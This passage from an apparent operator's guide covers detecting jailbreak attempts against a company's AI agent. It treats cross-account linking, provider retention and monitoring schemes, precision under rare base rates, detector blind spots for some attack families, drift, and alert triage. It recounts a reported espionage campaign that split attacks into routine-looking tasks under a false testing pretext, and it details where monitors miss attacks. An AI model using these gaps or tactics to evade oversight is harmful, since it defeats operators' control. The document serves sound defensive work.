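**Shared infrastructure and payment details** are mostly useful to providers, since a company's staff don't pay for their own accounts. The software can connect any two accounts that share a payment card, a device or an internet address. A connection is weaker evidence when many people could innocently share the detail. Two accounts that pay with the same card probably belong to the same person or business, while thousands of employees may use one office's internet address. Chains of weak connections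 are risky. If one account shares a card with a second, and the second shares an office internet address with a third, the first and third may be unrelated. A cautious rule would require two separate kinds of evidence before combining flags from different accounts.

Some attempts have only a target in common, with no shared wording or account details. At a press briefing that Axios covered, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. The two conversations might contain no similar sentences, and a detector might flag neither. To connect them, it would have to record which organisations and systems each session concerns, then review the sessions about one target together. At the invented company, this would also group the sessions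 of every engineer who works on the billing server, so a shared target is a reason to compare sessions but is only weak evidence of anyone's intent.

**Stolen credentials** put two users, the customer and the thief, behind one account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse it has found involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Each of a thief's requests can look ordinary on its own, so it is more useful to compare them with the account's usual networks, devices, hours, request volume and type of work. If an API key has been used to summarise invoices for six months and is then used one night to map networks from an unfamiliar address, the change deserves attention even if no single request breaks a rule. A new project or a business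 trip can cause some of the same changes, so asking the key's owner is usually the quickest way to check.

### Campaigns spread over many requests

Anthropic disclosed the best-known case in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. The operators split the work into small technical tasks that each looked routine, and claimed that the model was helping a security firm with defensive tests.

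A filter that judged one such task at a time could hardly distinguish this group from real penetration testers, who give agents much the same tasks. The difference is clearer across requests. A tester normally has a contract with one client, whereas this group targeted many unrelated organisations, and its agents sent requests far faster than people could type them. Anthropic is the only source for most of this account, including the attribution, but the detection problem is the same whoever ran the campaign.

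Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described a later operation with a similar structure, in which attackers targeted roughly 50 organisations, divided tasks among several agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If the same stolen password appears in two sessions, the sessions are probably connected, even if the accounts and wording differ. A detector can compare keyed hashes (scrambled versions) of the passwords, so it doesn't have to store the passwords themselves.

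### The price of keeping the data

All of these links require someone to keep records, and many businesses have chosen their provider's terms so that it keeps none. Under zero data retention, a provider's filters can still block an exchange, but the provider has no record of it to compare with later exchanges.

Anthropic ended that arrangement for its strongest models on 9 June 2026. It now keeps their prompts and outputs for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through another company's cloud. The rule changed little for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models, which have included Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 since 9 November. It describes 30 days as a minimum, because Anthropic keeps data longer for a safety investigation or when the law requires it.

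Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. These limits are sensible, but they didn't solve the problem for regulated businesses. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that to accept Anthropic as another holder of their data, these businesses had to notify their customers, change contracts and satisfy internal storage rules. The article also points out that Anthropic has argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" but hasn't shown that detection requires 30 days in particular.

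### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer must still keep the data for 30 days but can store it in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which does "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data.

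When the software detects a risk, it creates a record called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi, the record contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Metz writes that Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the data behind it.

Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports from the product's documentation that the stored safety records are in a protected format, which the customer's own staff can't read directly. An operator that wants to investigate quickly should therefore keep its own readable logs and include Anthropic's transcript identifiers in them, so that staff can easily read the transcript each identifier refers to.

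The system opened as a public beta for eligible customers on 23 November 2026 on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud, with Microsoft's to follow. On Anthropic's platform, Exame reports, it covers requests through the main Messages API but doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic runs for the customer. The exclusion of Managed Agents matters most here, because an operator could easily assume that a system for monitoring agents covers all of them. Anthropic lets some eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention until they can move to the new system.

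### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. The system sends OpenAI only an alert's category and severity, which OpenAI uses to decide whether enforcement is necessary. A customer that wants to appeal can choose to send OpenAI some of its records.

OpenAI's staff may therefore have to decide whether to act against an account without being able to read what it did. A security tester may trigger a cyber-attack alert with the same category and severity as a real attacker would. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that the company had given few details about how it would handle false positives. An appeal can correct a mistake only if the customer kept the relevant records and is willing to disclose them, but the customer chose zero retention to avoid such disclosure.

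OpenAI promised to publish a technical white paper in September 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that, until the paper appeared, outsiders could not check the claim that the system traces patterns across interactions without anyone at OpenAI reading them. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* summarizes a talk by the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team and describes the general approach. It includes confidential computing, which processes data in isolated hardware, and remote attestation, which lets an outside party verify what software is running there. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges. Updates are difficult because customers have to verify the monitoring software again after every change.

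The rollout began in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. In late November OpenAI also began an alpha test of Private Inference, which is meant to hide customers' prompts and responses from the company even while the model processes them.

### What each design leaves out

The table compares the three arrangements for business customers.

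| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic, or the cloud service through which the customer uses the model | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys |
| Who can read it | Automated systems, and approved Anthropic reviewers in limited cases | Automated systems, and the customer's staff when they review a case | Automated systems, and the customer from its own records |
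| What the provider learns from an alert | The flagged content, if a reviewer opens it | That there is an alert, with metadata but no content | Its category and severity |
| Who acts | Anthropic | The customer investigates and reports back | OpenAI decides on enforcement, and the customer investigates and can appeal |
| Main gap | Unflagged activity more than 30 days old | Files, batch results and managed agents are not automatically covered | OpenAI's staff can't check an alert against the content |

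None of the three gives the provider the operator's directory or its records of authorised tests, so the provider's software may still flag Ines for doing her job. When the customer reviews the alert, someone with those records can clear it. But the customer then has to staff the queue, and a small company may have nobody free. Customer review is also a weak check if the person misusing the agent runs the security team or owns the company.

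It is less clear whether the providers can connect attempts by an attacker who uses credentials stolen from several businesses. Both say they look for misuse across accounts, but neither says in its announcement whether those accounts can belong to different customers. If each customer's content stays separate, the provider may be able to compare only the alerts, and alerts with the same category and severity could easily be unrelated. A provider that holds all the content can also compare the wording, targets and stolen passwords. This is the strongest argument for central storage, though neither company has published detection rates to show how much it helps.

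### What an operator should log

The operator needs its own records, whatever the provider offers. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* recommends monitoring for near misses as well as misuse, so the log should include blocked attempts and scores just below the threshold. The following fields would support the methods described above.

| Field | What it is for |
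|---|---|
| Event and session identifiers, and the provider's request or transcript identifier | Matching a provider's alert to the operator's own record |
| A stable pseudonym for the user | Counting flags across sessions without showing names |
| Login or API key identifier (never the key itself), device and network address | Finding stolen credentials and linked accounts |
| Time of each event | Counting within a window and reconstructing the order |
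| Source of each text: user, agent, tool or document | Separating a jailbreak attempt from a prompt injection |
| Full messages, tool calls with their arguments, and results | Judging what the user asked for and what the agent did |
| Detector's score, threshold and action | Counting flags and near misses, and checking that blocks worked |
| Versions of the model, system prompt and detector | Explaining why the same text scored differently in two months |
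| User's permissions and any authorised test at that moment | Judging the request by the rules that applied then |

The pseudonym has to stay the same across sessions. Snowflake's aliases apply only within a session. They protect privacy well when a model reviews one trajectory, but they would make one person's ten attempts look like the work of ten people. The operator can keep the stable pseudonyms in the log, store the list of real names separately, and let reviewers open that list only for an alert.

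How long to keep the log depends on how slowly an attack might develop and how long the operator might take to discover it. Suppose someone steals an API key on day 1 and the company learns of it on day 50. With 30 days of logs, the records of the thief's first 19 days are gone, including any that might show how the theft happened. But complete logs of an operations agent contain customer records and employees' conversations, so each extra month of logs also increases the amount of sensitive data a thief could steal.

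A reasonable compromise is to keep different fields for different periods. An operator could start by keeping full content for 30 days, Anthropic's minimum, and extend that if its investigations often begin later. It could keep identifiers, times, scores and actions for a year, since they take up little space and reveal much less. For flagged messages, it could also keep keyed hashes of the three-word sequences, which would let it recognise a near-copy months after deleting the text. Content connected to an open investigation should be exempt from automatic deletion until the case closes. The operator should test that exemption in advance, because if it fails, a scheduled deletion could destroy evidence that reviewers are still reading.

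## Setting the threshold when attempts are rare

An operator has to choose the score above which a detector raises a flag. Jailbreak attempts are so rare that a detector with a seemingly low false-positive rate can raise twenty false flags for every correct one. The right threshold therefore depends on the operator's traffic as well as on the detector.

### How many flags are real

Suppose the invented company's detector catches 90% of attempts and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sessions. On an average day it flags 9 of the 10 sessions that contain an attempt, along with about 200 of the other 19,990. Of the roughly 209 flagged sessions, 9 contain an attempt, so precision is about 4%.

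In general, let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* sessions, *N* × *b* contain an attempt, and the detector flags a share *d* of them. The other *N* × (1 − *b*) are ordinary, and it flags a share *f* of those. Precision is the number of real flags divided by the number of all flags, and *N* cancels out:

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

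If the company could reduce the false-positive rate to 0.05% without missing any more attempts, it would get about 10 false flags alongside the 9 correct ones. Precision would then be about 47% (9 out of 19).

Catching more attempts raises precision much less than reducing false positives does. If the original detector caught all 10 attempts instead of 9, precision would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%, whereas halving its false-positive rate would raise it to 8.3%. When attempts are rare, the ratio of real flags to false ones is roughly *d* × *b* / *f*. The false-positive rate therefore has to be slightly below the base rate, about 0.045% here, for half the flags to be real.

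Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this calculation to software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 ordinary records. At that false-alarm rate, a more realistic detection rate of 70% would make 58% of the alarms real. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real at best.

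Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor in a detector's performance is how well it suppresses false alarms, and he expected staff to learn to ignore a system that raised too many. He cites a US Marine Corps manual from the 1940s that advises getting around alarm systems by day, when the guards are used to false alarms. His traffic figures were assumptions, but the argument holds for any rare event.

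An operator doesn't know its base rate, so it should calculate precision for several plausible base rates. The table assumes 20,000 sessions a day and a 90% detection rate.

| Attempts per day | Precision at 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 82% | 90% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 31% | 47% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.3% | 8.3% |

Precision can fall sharply when fewer people try to jailbreak the agent, even if the detector does not change. For this reason, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against impersonation, recommends reporting precision over a range of base rates. It also suggests checking only high-value decision points, where attacks are more concentrated.

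At the invented company, these might be the sessions in which the agent exports data, deletes something or changes permissions. Suppose there are 1,000 such sessions a day and they include 8 of the 10 attempts. With the original error rates, the detector would raise about 7 real flags and 10 false ones, for a precision of 42%. But it would never examine the other two attempts. The false-positive rate would probably also be higher in these sessions, because legitimate exports look more like attacks than most work does. If that rate were 5%, precision would be 13%.

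### What a higher threshold costs

Every session that scores above 0.7 also scores above 0.5, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 can only remove flags. Some of the removed flags will normally be on real attempts, because the scores of attempts and ordinary sessions overlap. The invented company might get the following daily averages.

| Threshold | Attempts flagged, out of 10 | Ordinary sessions flagged | Precision |
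|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 7.5 | 40 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 56% |

At the highest threshold, more than half the flagged sessions are real attempts, but the detector misses half of all attempts. To get 47% precision and still catch 90% of attempts, the company needs a detector that separates attempts from ordinary sessions better, or more evidence about each session.

A second stage can provide both. Suppose a first stage that takes little compute flags 98% of attempts and 5% of ordinary sessions. It passes on 9.8 attempts and about 1,000 ordinary sessions a day, so the base rate at the second stage is about 1%, roughly twenty times the original rate. If the second stage confirms 92% of those attempts and 1% of the ordinary sessions, 9 real flags and 10 false ones remain. Together, the two stages have a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

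The calculation is valid only if the second stage's error rates were measured on sessions that the first stage flagged. The ordinary sessions in that group are the ones that look most suspicious, so the second stage may misjudge them too. If it wrongly confirmed 10% of them instead of 1%, it would produce 100 false flags and precision would fall to 8%. The second stage also can't catch an attempt that the first stage has cleared.

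Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold of their two-stage cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. They set the second so that the second-stage classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

### What AUROC measures

Researchers often compare detectors without choosing a threshold. They plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve is AUROC, the measure used earlier for SafeDream. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary input, and it is 0.5 for a detector that guesses.

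AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing tests with different proportions of attacks. But it covers all false-positive rates, including those too high for anyone to use, such as flagging 40% of ordinary work. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the low false-positive rates needed in production.

Suppose every prompt in one family of attacks scores higher than 94% of ordinary prompts but lower than the other 6%. The AUROC for that family is 0.94. If the operator sets the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of ordinary prompts, the detector catches none of these attacks, but at 7% it would catch all of them.

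### Thresholds set on the wrong prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found failures much like this one. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of known harmless and malicious prompts.
- GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how the model's weights would change if it were trained on the prompt, with those of safe and unsafe examples.
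- HiddenDetect looks for activations associated with refusal.
- The fourth detector is a linear probe.

A perplexity filter that scores text in windows served as a baseline. The researchers tested all five against twelve published families of jailbreaks on four older open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna).

They first scored 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and set the threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceeded. This is the usual way to calibrate a detector, and it should produce about 5% false positives on similar prompts. They then measured the false-positive rate on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains messages from real chatbot users.

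On those messages, MTK's false-positive rate was 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. The probe, GradSafe and the perplexity filter exceeded 5% on all four models, and HiddenDetect did so on three. On a second set of real messages, from WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could produce a rate of up to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. MTK also did better when calibrated on equally small samples from ToxicChat, so the type of prompt mattered more than the number.

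The poor calibration also made detection look better than it was. With the threshold from Dolly, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks on Llama 2. When the researchers recalibrated the threshold on real messages to bring false positives back to about 5%, MTK caught 57.0%.

Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not exactly. An operations agent's traffic resembles neither dataset, so its operator shouldn't rely on a threshold from either.

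### Families that the average hides

After recalibration, MTK's results still varied greatly between attack families. The table shows its results for five families on Llama 2, at a false-positive rate of about 5%.

| Attack family | AUROC | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.969 | 93.6% |
| TAP | 0.944 | 80.0% |
| SAA | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| JailJudge | 0.895 | 54.8% |

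MTK has almost the same AUROC on TAP and SAA attacks, but it caught a share of the TAP attacks seven times as large as its share of the SAA attacks. It missed most SAA attacks because their scores clustered just below the threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues lowered the threshold, false positives rose from 5.4% to 7.6% and detection of SAA attacks rose from 11.4% to 100%.

MTK caught every SAA attack on Mistral, so SAA isn't simply a hard family. On the same model, MTK caught only 10.8% of the AutoDAN attacks. Other detectors had the same problem. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, the detector caught less than 20% of at least one sizeable family despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more on that family.

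The results were much worse at a false-positive rate of 1%. The ranges in the next table cover the four models, and each detection rate is an average over the twelve families.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Detection at 5% false positives | Detection at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.912–0.962 | 55.4–74.2% | 12.5–36.9% |
| GradSafe | 0.786–0.947 | 35.0–69.7% | 17.8–22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591–0.930 | 8.5–52.9% | 0.8–26.8% |
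| Linear probe | 0.881–0.950 | 40.3–70.5% | 18.8–41.6% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.521–0.595 | 12.1–25.2% | 8.5–17.1% |

The best internal detector averaged 41.6%. At the invented company, these rates would produce about 4 real flags and 200 false ones a day, for a precision of 2%.

AUROC can be misleading when choosing a detector. On Llama 2, the perplexity filter's AUROC was 0.574, close to guessing, while MTK's was 0.935. Yet at a 1% false positive rate, the perplexity filter caught 17.1% of attacks and MTK caught 12.5%. The filter caught every SAA attack but did badly on attacks in fluent text, so it is a poor detector by itself but useful alongside one that misses SAA.

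### Fixing one family can weaken others

An obvious response to a missed family of attacks is to give the detector examples of it. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with MTK, which compares each prompt with a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. They replaced 200 of the malicious prompts with ones resembling SAA and reset the threshold to give 5% false positives. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with more prompts of the original kind.

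| Model | SAA detected, before → after | Other eleven families, before → after | Other eleven in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% | 78.9% |
| Mistral | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% | 41.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% | 55.9% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new examples fixed the SAA problem, but average detection of the other families fell by six or seven percentage points. The control suggests that the SAA examples caused this drop. On Llama 2, the control caused a similar loss, so the loss there can't be attributed to the SAA examples. On Mistral, the new examples lowered detection of SAA and nearly eliminated detection of the other families.

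MTK is particularly sensitive to such changes. At each layer, it finds the harmless examples nearest to the prompt and counts how many malicious ones are closer. It then flags prompts whose pattern of counts across the layers is unusual. Replacing a few examples therefore changes the counts for every prompt, including the ordinary ones that determine the threshold. Other detectors may be more stable, but the experiment is a good reason to retest all families after adding one.

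When the researchers randomly redrew the bank of reference prompts and kept the test prompts the same, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The random seeds in MTK's published settings gave unusually good results, ranking first or second out of about 50 by average AUROC on each model. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why, but a buyer should ask for results from several versions of a detector.

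These findings come from tests of small, old models on single prompts, not agent sessions. The researchers adapted some of the detectors themselves, and three of the families contained fewer than 50 prompts. With 500 ordinary test prompts, a 1% false-positive rate is five flags, so the actual rates varied from 0.4% to 2.0%. The detectors also read only the prompt, while Anthropic's production system also monitors the response.

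Nobody adapted the attacks to the detectors, so the detection rates are probably too high for a determined attacker who tries to evade them. But the average gives each attack family equal weight, so an operator whose attackers mostly use a well-covered family would catch more.

### The same problem in agent sessions

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied whole agent trajectories in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. Their attacks were prompt injections, but the arithmetic is the same for jailbreaks. In the evaluations they reviewed that mixed attacks or anomalies with normal data, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data, and none of the eleven varied that share.

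One of their own detectors, a simple classifier based on which tools the agent used and how it behaved, had an AUROC of 0.879. It caught 77.1% of the attacks in the test and flagged 19.2% of the other sessions. If 2% of sessions contained a successful attack, only 7.6% of its flags would be real. At 0.1%, the figure would be 0.4%.

Precision depended heavily on the kind of harmless session. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless but difficult to distinguish from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. An operator with many security testers should therefore expect lower precision than one whose staff mostly close tickets, even with the same detector and base rate.

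Good results on one benchmark were also a poor predictor of results on another. Detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one set of sessions did no better than guessing on a second set, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, partly because they had learned quirks of the data. In the second set, five fixed strings appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in no ordinary session, so a text search for those strings would have scored almost perfectly.

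AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that the researchers had not trained on either set, did much better, with an AUROC of 0.93 on the second set. It uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't give it. But with an open Llama model, its precision at a 2% attack rate would still be only 9.6%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, precision would be 32% on the second set and 5.4% on the first, so the monitor still needs to be tested on local sessions even with a better model.

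### When traffic and attacks change

A well-chosen threshold can stop working when ordinary use changes. Abbasi and colleagues simulated the arrival of new tools by hiding tool names that their detectors had seen in training. With every name hidden, the false-positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7% for the simple classifier and from 4.5% to 73.7% for a neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls. When the researchers also hid some names at random during training, the network's rate stayed between 5% and 7%. An operator that gives its agent a new tool should therefore check the threshold before relying on the flags.

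Attacks also change over time, which is known as drift. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's prompts and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week on all the prompts so far, using the detector's own decisions as labels for the new ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of attacks, compared with 95.8% without retraining. Using human labels instead did no better. The detector's own labels worked because the attacks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to recognise most of the next week's attacks.

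Retraining a detector on examples it labelled itself may not work as well where attempts are rare. About one prompt in six in the collection was a jailbreak, so nearly everything the detector labelled a jailbreak was one. At the invented company, a detector with the same error rates would flag about 10 real attempts and 20 ordinary sessions a day. Two thirds of the new jailbreak examples would be ordinary work, and retraining on them could teach the detector to flag more ordinary work. A person should check the flagged examples before they go into the training data.

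Retraining also didn't prepare the detector for a sudden change. It caught only 10% and 14% of the harmful attacks from two computer-generated families absent from its training data. Piet and colleagues built a slower second system for such cases. When a response looks harmful, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it. The system then tries the same jailbreak with ten other forbidden requests on a small model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the jailbreak is probably general-purpose. This system caught 51% and 79% of the two new families. Because it runs only after a response looks harmful, it is better at discovering new techniques than at blocking their first use.

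The collection is limited to single prompts that people wrote to work with many requests, and none of the attackers adapted to the detector. The researchers also simulated part of the daily mix using votes from a website that listed jailbreaks.

Another approach is to raise an alarm when incoming attacks stop resembling any known family. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, measure how unusual each prompt's activations would be for each known family. Their detector, which needs no examples of a new family, averages these scores over the last ten prompts and picks the family that fits best. It raises the alarm if even the best fit is poor three times in a row.

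In tests that treated one of eleven attack methods as unknown, this detector detected the new method in 45.8% of cases. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole history detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 test streams that contained a single known method throughout. New methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect, which is less serious if the resemblance also lets the existing detector catch them.

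The main obstacle to using this method is that Qian and colleagues assume the stream contains only attacks. Most sessions an operator flags are ordinary, and they would register as a new kind of attack by this measure. The method would work better on attempts that reviewers have confirmed, but at a few a day, filling the window of ten could take days.

### Choosing a threshold in practice

The operator should start with a random sample of its own traffic that covers all the groups who use the agent. It can set the threshold on one week's sessions and measure the false-positive rate on the next week's. One day of data is too little to measure a very low rate. At 0.05%, the invented company would expect 10 false flags a day, and a count of 10 is compatible with a true average of about 5 to 18. A week with 70 false flags would narrow that range to about 8 to 13 a day. The real uncertainty is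 larger because false flags cluster on certain people.

Unlabelled traffic also contains real attempts, which can make the threshold much too strict when the company allows few false flags. If the company wants 10 false flags a day, it might put the threshold just below the day's tenth-highest score. But if nine of the ten highest scores belong to real attempts, this threshold allows only one false flag. Someone should therefore read the highest-scoring sessions and remove the real attempts before calculating the threshold.

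The next step is to measure detection on test attempts, separately for each family. Public jailbreak collections provide some test attempts, but staff who want to get around a company rule are more likely to claim an emergency, ask politely or divide the job into parts. The company's testers should write examples of each. Fifty per family is a reasonable start, though the estimate will still be imprecise. If the detector catches 45 of the 50, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. The operator should look at the worst families before the average, because attackers can keep using whatever works.

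The threshold depends on how many flags the reviewers can handle and how much harm a missed attempt could cause. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of the false-positive and miss rates, giving the most weight to false positives on ordinary use. An operator using this method needs to account for how many sessions a percentage point of each rate represents. At the invented company, one point of false positives is 200 sessions a day, while one point of missed attempts is one attempt every ten days.

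It may be easier to compare the extra attempts caught with the extra false flags. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 2.5 more attempts a day and adds 36 false flags, or about 14 for each extra attempt. Lowering it again to 0.5 catches 1.5 more and adds 160 false flags, or about 107 for each. If the company would accept 50 false flags to catch one more attempt, it should choose 0.7. If its reviewers can't handle the total of about 47 flags a day at that threshold, it needs a second stage, more reviewers or a higher threshold.

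The acceptable number of false flags can depend on the action. Preventing an export of the customer table may be worth 107 false flags, but preventing someone from learning the wording of the system prompt may not be. The company could therefore set a lower threshold for sessions in which the agent can do irreversible damage. It should calibrate each group of sessions separately, since a threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate overall may give a much higher rate in sessions that involve exports.

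After launch, the operator should repeat these measurements whenever the model, system prompt, tools or detector changes, and at regular intervals in between. The daily number of flags gives an early warning. If the company normally gets 19 flags a day, it can expect the count to vary by four or five either way, so 40 would suggest that something has changed. A stable count is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a new family of attacks that the detector misses produces no flags.

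Reading random unflagged sessions is a slow way to find such a family. With one missed attempt among nearly 19,800 unflagged sessions a day, a reviewer who read 200 of them daily would find one about every 99 days. Operators can search more efficiently by reading sessions that scored just below the threshold and adding newly published attacks to the test set. After retraining the detector to catch the family, the operator should set the threshold again and rerun the tests for every other family before deploying the new version.

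## Handling alerts and confirmed jailbreaks

The threshold determines how many flags reviewers must read. At six minutes each, the 209 daily flags from the invented company's original detector take about 21 hours to review, and the 19 from its two-stage version take about two. One reviewer working eight hours a day can read 80 flags, so the original detector's backlog would grow by 129 a day and pass 900 within a week.

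The six-minute average may not hold for both detectors. Suppose a false flag takes 4.5 minutes to close and a real attempt takes 40, because someone has to trace what the agent did. The original detector's 200 false flags and 9 real ones then take 21 hours, which fits the average. But the two-stage detector's 10 false flags and 9 real ones take nearly seven hours, not the two hours that a six-minute average would predict. When precision improves, the remaining flags are harder on average, so the operator should plan for more staff time per flag.

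### From a flag to a label

Suppose Paul, the accountant from the earlier example, asks for a port scan, and the agent refuses and explains the rule. He pastes in Ines's claim of authorisation, tries the same text in a new session, and then asks for a scan of just one machine. The detector flags the last three requests.

The software should merge the three flags into one alert. A reviewer who reads them separately does the same work three times and may not notice that the user kept trying. A reasonable rule is to merge flags that share a user and a target within 24 hours, and to count the attempts. Broader rules are risky because they can mix unrelated activity. If the software merged every flag about the billing network, Paul's requests would share an alert with Ines's authorised scan, and a reviewer who recognised her test might dismiss both.

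The software then attaches what the reviewer would otherwise have to look up. For Paul, this includes the first refusal, each proposed tool call and whether it ran, his role, and the open security tests with the testers' names. The alert should show his permissions at the time of the request, since they may change before anyone reads it. If a language model does the first review, it should receive these facts in fields that the transcript can't alter. Otherwise it might treat Paul's claim of authorisation as if it came from the company's records.

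The company should also rank alerts by multiplying the probability that each attempt is real by the harm it could cause. The detector score alone doesn't measure that harm. Suppose one alert has a 90% chance of being an attempt to read the system prompt, which the company gives a harm value of 1. Another has a 30% chance of being an attempt to export the customer table, with a harm value of 100. The products are 0.9 and 30, so the possible export comes first. An alert should move up if the session is still open, because a fast reviewer may still be able to prevent harm. No scan ran in Paul's case, so his alert can wait a few hours. The company should also set a maximum wait, such as three days, so that reviewers eventually read the low-ranked alerts.

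The reviewer has to establish what the agent did, who wrote the instruction that led to it, whether a rule forbade the action and whether the user knew about the rule. In Paul's case, the answers suggest a failed jailbreak attempt. The table shows how each finding affects the detector's statistics and who handles it.

| Finding | Label for the jailbreak detector | Who acts next |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempt, failed or successful | Correct flag | Security team, and the model provider if the technique worked |
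| Prompt injection | False flag for jailbreaks, but worth having | Security team, which removes the planted text |
| Misuse without a jailbreak | False flag for jailbreaks, but worth having | Whoever sets the permissions |
| Agent overreach | False flag for jailbreaks, but worth having | The team that builds the agent |
| Ordinary work | False flag | Nobody, unless the same mistake recurs |
| Not enough evidence | Counted separately | The reviewer, if more evidence arrives |

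The company will later use these labels to calculate precision and retrain the detector. If the review form offered only "attempt" and "ordinary work", reviewers would have to guess in unclear cases, and their guesses would go into the training data. The company can estimate how reliable the labels are by having a second person review one alert in ten without seeing the first decision. At 19 alerts a day, that adds about two reviews a day.

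### The range of responses

An operator can respond to a flag in several ways, which differ in how easy they are to undo and how badly they affect an innocent user.

| Response | How to undo it | Cost of a wrong flag |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Nothing to undo | Storage, and a reviewer's time |
| Warn the user | Nothing to undo, though an attacker learns that a detector noticed | A moment's annoyance |
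| Reroute to a weaker model | Send the next request to the stronger model | A worse answer, or a task that fails |
| Pause a tool | Turn it back on | Work that needs the tool has to wait |
| Stop the session | Start a new one, and repair anything left half done | Lost work, and possibly inconsistent data |
| Suspend the account | Restore access after a review | Hours or days without the agent, and some embarrassment |

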